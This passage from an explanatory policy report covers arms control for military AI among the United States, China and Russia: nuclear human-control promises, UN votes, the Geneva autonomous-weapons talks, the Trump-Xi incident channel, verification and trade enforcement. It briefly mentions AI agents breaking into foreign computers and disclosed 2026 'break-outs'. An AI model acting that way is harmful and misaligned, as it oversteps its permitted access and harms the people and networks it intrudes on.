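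For AI, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan's opening line was that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Similarly, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, the head of a lobbying group funded by Meta accused American lawmakers like him of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

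These episodes suggest that talk of a race weakens the people who want restraint, but they don't show that it has changed what the Chinese government builds. The State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI before most Americans had begun to worry about a race with China, so Chinese leaders did not need American rhetoric to want first place. Since 2022, the United States has also restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, which gives Chinese leaders more than rhetoric to react to. If American officials stopped using the word "race" but kept the chip controls, Chinese officials would probably pay more attention to the controls than to the change in wording.

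## What have the three governments agreed, and would it hold?

The United States, China and Russia have no treaty on military AI. American and Chinese leaders have made each other a few promises, different countries have signed some voluntary principles at different times, and talks in Geneva will run until 2028. Most of these concern keeping people involved in the use of force. None of the three governments has agreed to limit how powerful its AI becomes or how quickly.

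### The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American and Chinese governments' summaries of the meeting both include this point. The two leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not explain what that would involve.

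Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2022. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Russia took no part in the Lima agreement.

The promise will probably hold, because it requires very little. Hardly any leader wants a machine that could start a nuclear war without permission. Even the Soviet "dead hand" left the last step to officers in a bunker. But the promise, like similar ones by other governments, still allows AI to detect a supposed attack and recommend a response.

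### Summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier.

The United States used the summit to launch its own declaration on military AI. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. An early draft included a request that states keep people involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, but American officials removed it from the final text.

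The blueprint that about 60 countries endorsed at the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, included the same idea. The United States supported it, but China did not. The text went further than what Xi accepted in Lima two months later, because "informing" a decision would cover early warning and intelligence.

At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final principles. The United States and China both declined, although the principles were voluntary and both countries had backed a summit text three years earlier. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while rivals moved ahead.

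### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly cannot bind its members on these subjects, but its votes record their positions. The December 2025 results come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports the October 2026 vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee.

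| Subject and date | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Did not vote against | Against |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Did not vote against | Against |

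In its 2025 nuclear resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although three of the four had already promised to keep people in control of nuclear use. Some of the opposition may be because the resolution covers more than those promises did. A government can promise that its leader will make the decision and still object to other countries telling it how to run its satellites and computers.

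The resolution on military AI in general asked for much less. Its main practical result was three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but in 2025 American diplomats said the new resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connected the change to Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The change is one of the better examples of talk about a race affecting government policy, though the administration has also opposed international regulation of many other things.

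### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose members the company founders addressed in 2017. The members last added a protocol in 2003. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026 after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Campaigners want those properties mainly to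 protect civilians, but the properties also matter for preventing an unwanted war. A government can hardly explain an accident to its rival if it cannot trace why its own weapon fired.

Before the treaty's review conference in November, seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's committees, suggested 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold expected fierce opposition from the United States and Russia, which preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

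The governments resisting a binding treaty largely got their way. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to write "an international instrument" and left open whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). American delegates favoured voluntary norms. Russian delegates raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the 128 member states as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

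Supporters could negotiate somewhere else, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, China and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty might discourage smaller countries from buying autonomous weapons, but it would do little about a clash between American and Chinese drones. Members could also leave when a neighbour looked threatening. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

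### Washington and Shenzhen, autumn 2026

The United States and China made more progress with each other than either made at the United Nations. Trump hosted Xi in Washington in late September, and both governments published statements afterwards. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes three results that bear on AI or on military crises:

- a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents
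- a dialogue on AI, with a meeting scheduled for November
- a plan to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two armed forces and communicating during them

The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details. Neither government publicly defined an "AI-related incident". The term could mean a stray drone, a company's AI agents breaking into foreign computers, or a model helping a terrorist, and each would require a different official to answer the phone. The White House said the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

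An incident channel is useful only if people answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. In 2022, China suspended several military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Chinese leaders have treated military contact partly as a favour, and have withdrawn it at tense moments, when it would be most useful.

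The Xi-Trump summit did not slow the frontier AI race. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting left competition over technology unresolved, and Trump still refused to slow down.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the broadcaster CNBC about a further agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways: people should be involved "in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

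A promise to involve people in any military decision differs from one that covers only the launch of a major operation. Under the first, an autonomous weapon could not pick its own target. The second would let an officer order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose what to hit. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since someone who watches a screen is involved. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

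Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American companies still needed to keep their lead. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres. The two policies are compatible, because a country can compete hard over chips and still want its rival to keep officers in charge of missiles. But China would have less reason to open its data centres to American inspectors while the US was trying to keep advanced chips out of them.

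### Does China's record fit the American account?

The public description of the Shenzhen agreement comes from a television interview with Bessent. His account is plausible because the Chinese government has often said that people should remain responsible for weapons, and Xi had already accepted this for nuclear weapons. When he did, both governments put it in writing the same day.

China's record also suggests that it would read the agreement narrowly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, Chinese diplomats said in 2023 that they would support a binding ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons once countries agreed on a definition and "conditions are ripe". Under the definition China set out in Geneva in 2018, such a weapon would kill, act without any human intervention from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that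 exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a drone with an off switch would fall outside the definition even if it chose all its own targets.

China also declined to endorse the Seoul and A Coruña texts and abstained in a December 2025 vote on autonomous weapons, and it is buying AI to help its officers make decisions. All of this is compatible with a promise to keep people involved in major operations. So is the American directive on autonomous weapons, which already requires human judgment over the use of force. The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, may therefore commit both countries to roughly what they say they are already doing.

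### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control has worked best with things people can count. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads. Missiles need factories, fuel and launchers, and can't be copied quickly in large numbers.

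A model is a file that anyone can copy to a thousand machines, and an approval step is often a few lines of code or a setting. If a treaty required an officer to press a button before a drone fires, an inspector could visit a base and see the button working, and that night a technician could install a version that approves every target automatically after five seconds. The drone would look the same, and foreign satellite images would show no change. The Patriot's two firing modes likewise shared one launcher.

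Governments would also resist letting a rival read their software. An engineer who knew how a targeting program recognised a tank could work out how to hide one. A partial solution is to compute a short digital fingerprint of the program, which changes whenever anyone alters the code. Inspectors could record the fingerprint and return months later to confirm that it was the same, without reading the code. But they would learn only about the drones their hosts chose to show them, and in a war like the one in Ukraine, legitimate updates would change the fingerprint often.

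Even honest compliance might not achieve much. Inspectors could confirm that an officer approves each strike, but not that the officer has the time, training or confidence to refuse.

### What could be checked

Frontier AI is easier to monitor than weapons software because it needs a lot of equipment. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its cooling plant and its power lines, and its electricity supply sets a rough upper limit on how many chips it can run. A rival could learn from this that a big project existed, but not whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to run existing ones for customers. Inspectors would need to enter the building or examine records of how its owner used the chips to find that out.

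A few factories, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, make the chips, so governments could register each one when it is made and later ask its owner to show where it is. Engineers could also build features into new chips that report their location or help prove how someone has used them. Chips already sold would lack those features, and the smuggling cases show that buyers can hide large numbers of them. As methods improve, developers may also need fewer chips each year to train a given model, so a limit set in 2027 could be too loose by 2029.

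These checks would work better for an agreement on pacing, like the global coordination Amodei wants, than for one on autonomous weapons. The computer that guides an attack drone is small and cheap, and satellites can't spot it.

For weapons, governments could regulate behaviour that both sides can see. In 1972, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It required crews to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks on each other. Neither navy had to inspect the other's ships, because each could see when the other came too close. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. If a Chinese drone boat had to stay a set distance from American warships, the US Navy could measure the distance without knowing whether a person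 or a program was steering.

Incident reports could be only partly verified. The public knows about the 2026 break-outs partly because American companies disclosed them, and the new channel could carry similar reports between governments. A government could leave out its worst accidents, especially those at home, but it would find it harder to hide one that damaged the other country's ship or network, which is the kind most likely to start a war.

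### Making a deal hold with trade

Detecting a violation helps only if the violator faces consequences. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed using trade to make an AI deal between the United States and China hold. Countries that earn a great deal from trading with each other stand to lose that income if one of them cheats.

The RAND game about the pace of AI development gives an idea of how much trade a country would have to lose to be deterred from cheating. When the danger from racing was small, a country that cheated on mutual restraint got a payoff of 6.6 instead of 6. If the victim always caught the cheat and cut off trade worth more than that 0.6 gain, cheating would leave the country worse off. If the victim had only a 50% chance of noticing, the trade would need to be worth more than 1.2. With a 10% chance, it would need to be worth more than 6,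 which is as much as the whole benefit of restraint, so trade can support verification but can't replace it.

Recent events suggest that the United States and China could use trade to enforce an AI agreement, because each can hurt the other. After Trump raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the resulting shortage helped push Washington towards a truce. But if the two countries cut trade over ordinary quarrels, they have less trade left to threaten when one of them breaks an AI agreement. At the September summit they extended their tariff truce by only two months.

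Each country is also trying to depend less on the other, which weakens future trade threats. Bessent said China had ordered few of the American H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it wanted to build its own. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might also accept any commercial loss to build it. Trade threats would therefore work best while leaders on both sides doubted that superintelligence would bring such dominance.

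### Where Russia stands

Russia has opposed or stayed outside nearly every measure described here. It voted against all four UN resolutions in the table, and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result in Geneva to Russian opposition. Russian troops are experimenting with autonomous drones in Ukraine, which gives the government a clear reason to avoid new rules.

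Russia does want the United Nations to discuss civilian AI. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft resolution on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The text excludes military uses, because Russia wants a say in the technology it lacks while keeping its weapons out of the discussion. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, told Kommersant that the resolution's supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations, which fits Putin's older complaint about a Western monopoly on AI.

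Most proposals for a deal leave Russia out. That is reasonable if the aim is to slow the frontier AI race, because Russia has too few advanced chips to overtake anyone during a pause. Excluding Russia makes much less sense for nuclear risk. It has the most warheads, and a US-China promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons does not cover them. New START no longer covers them either. Inspectors last visited a base in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

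A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union could provide a starting point. The two countries promised to tell each other at once if a nuclear weapon might go off by accident, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could lead to nuclear war. The agreement has no end date. It does not mention AI, but its terms would cover a false alarm from an AI system and might cover an attempt to deceive one.
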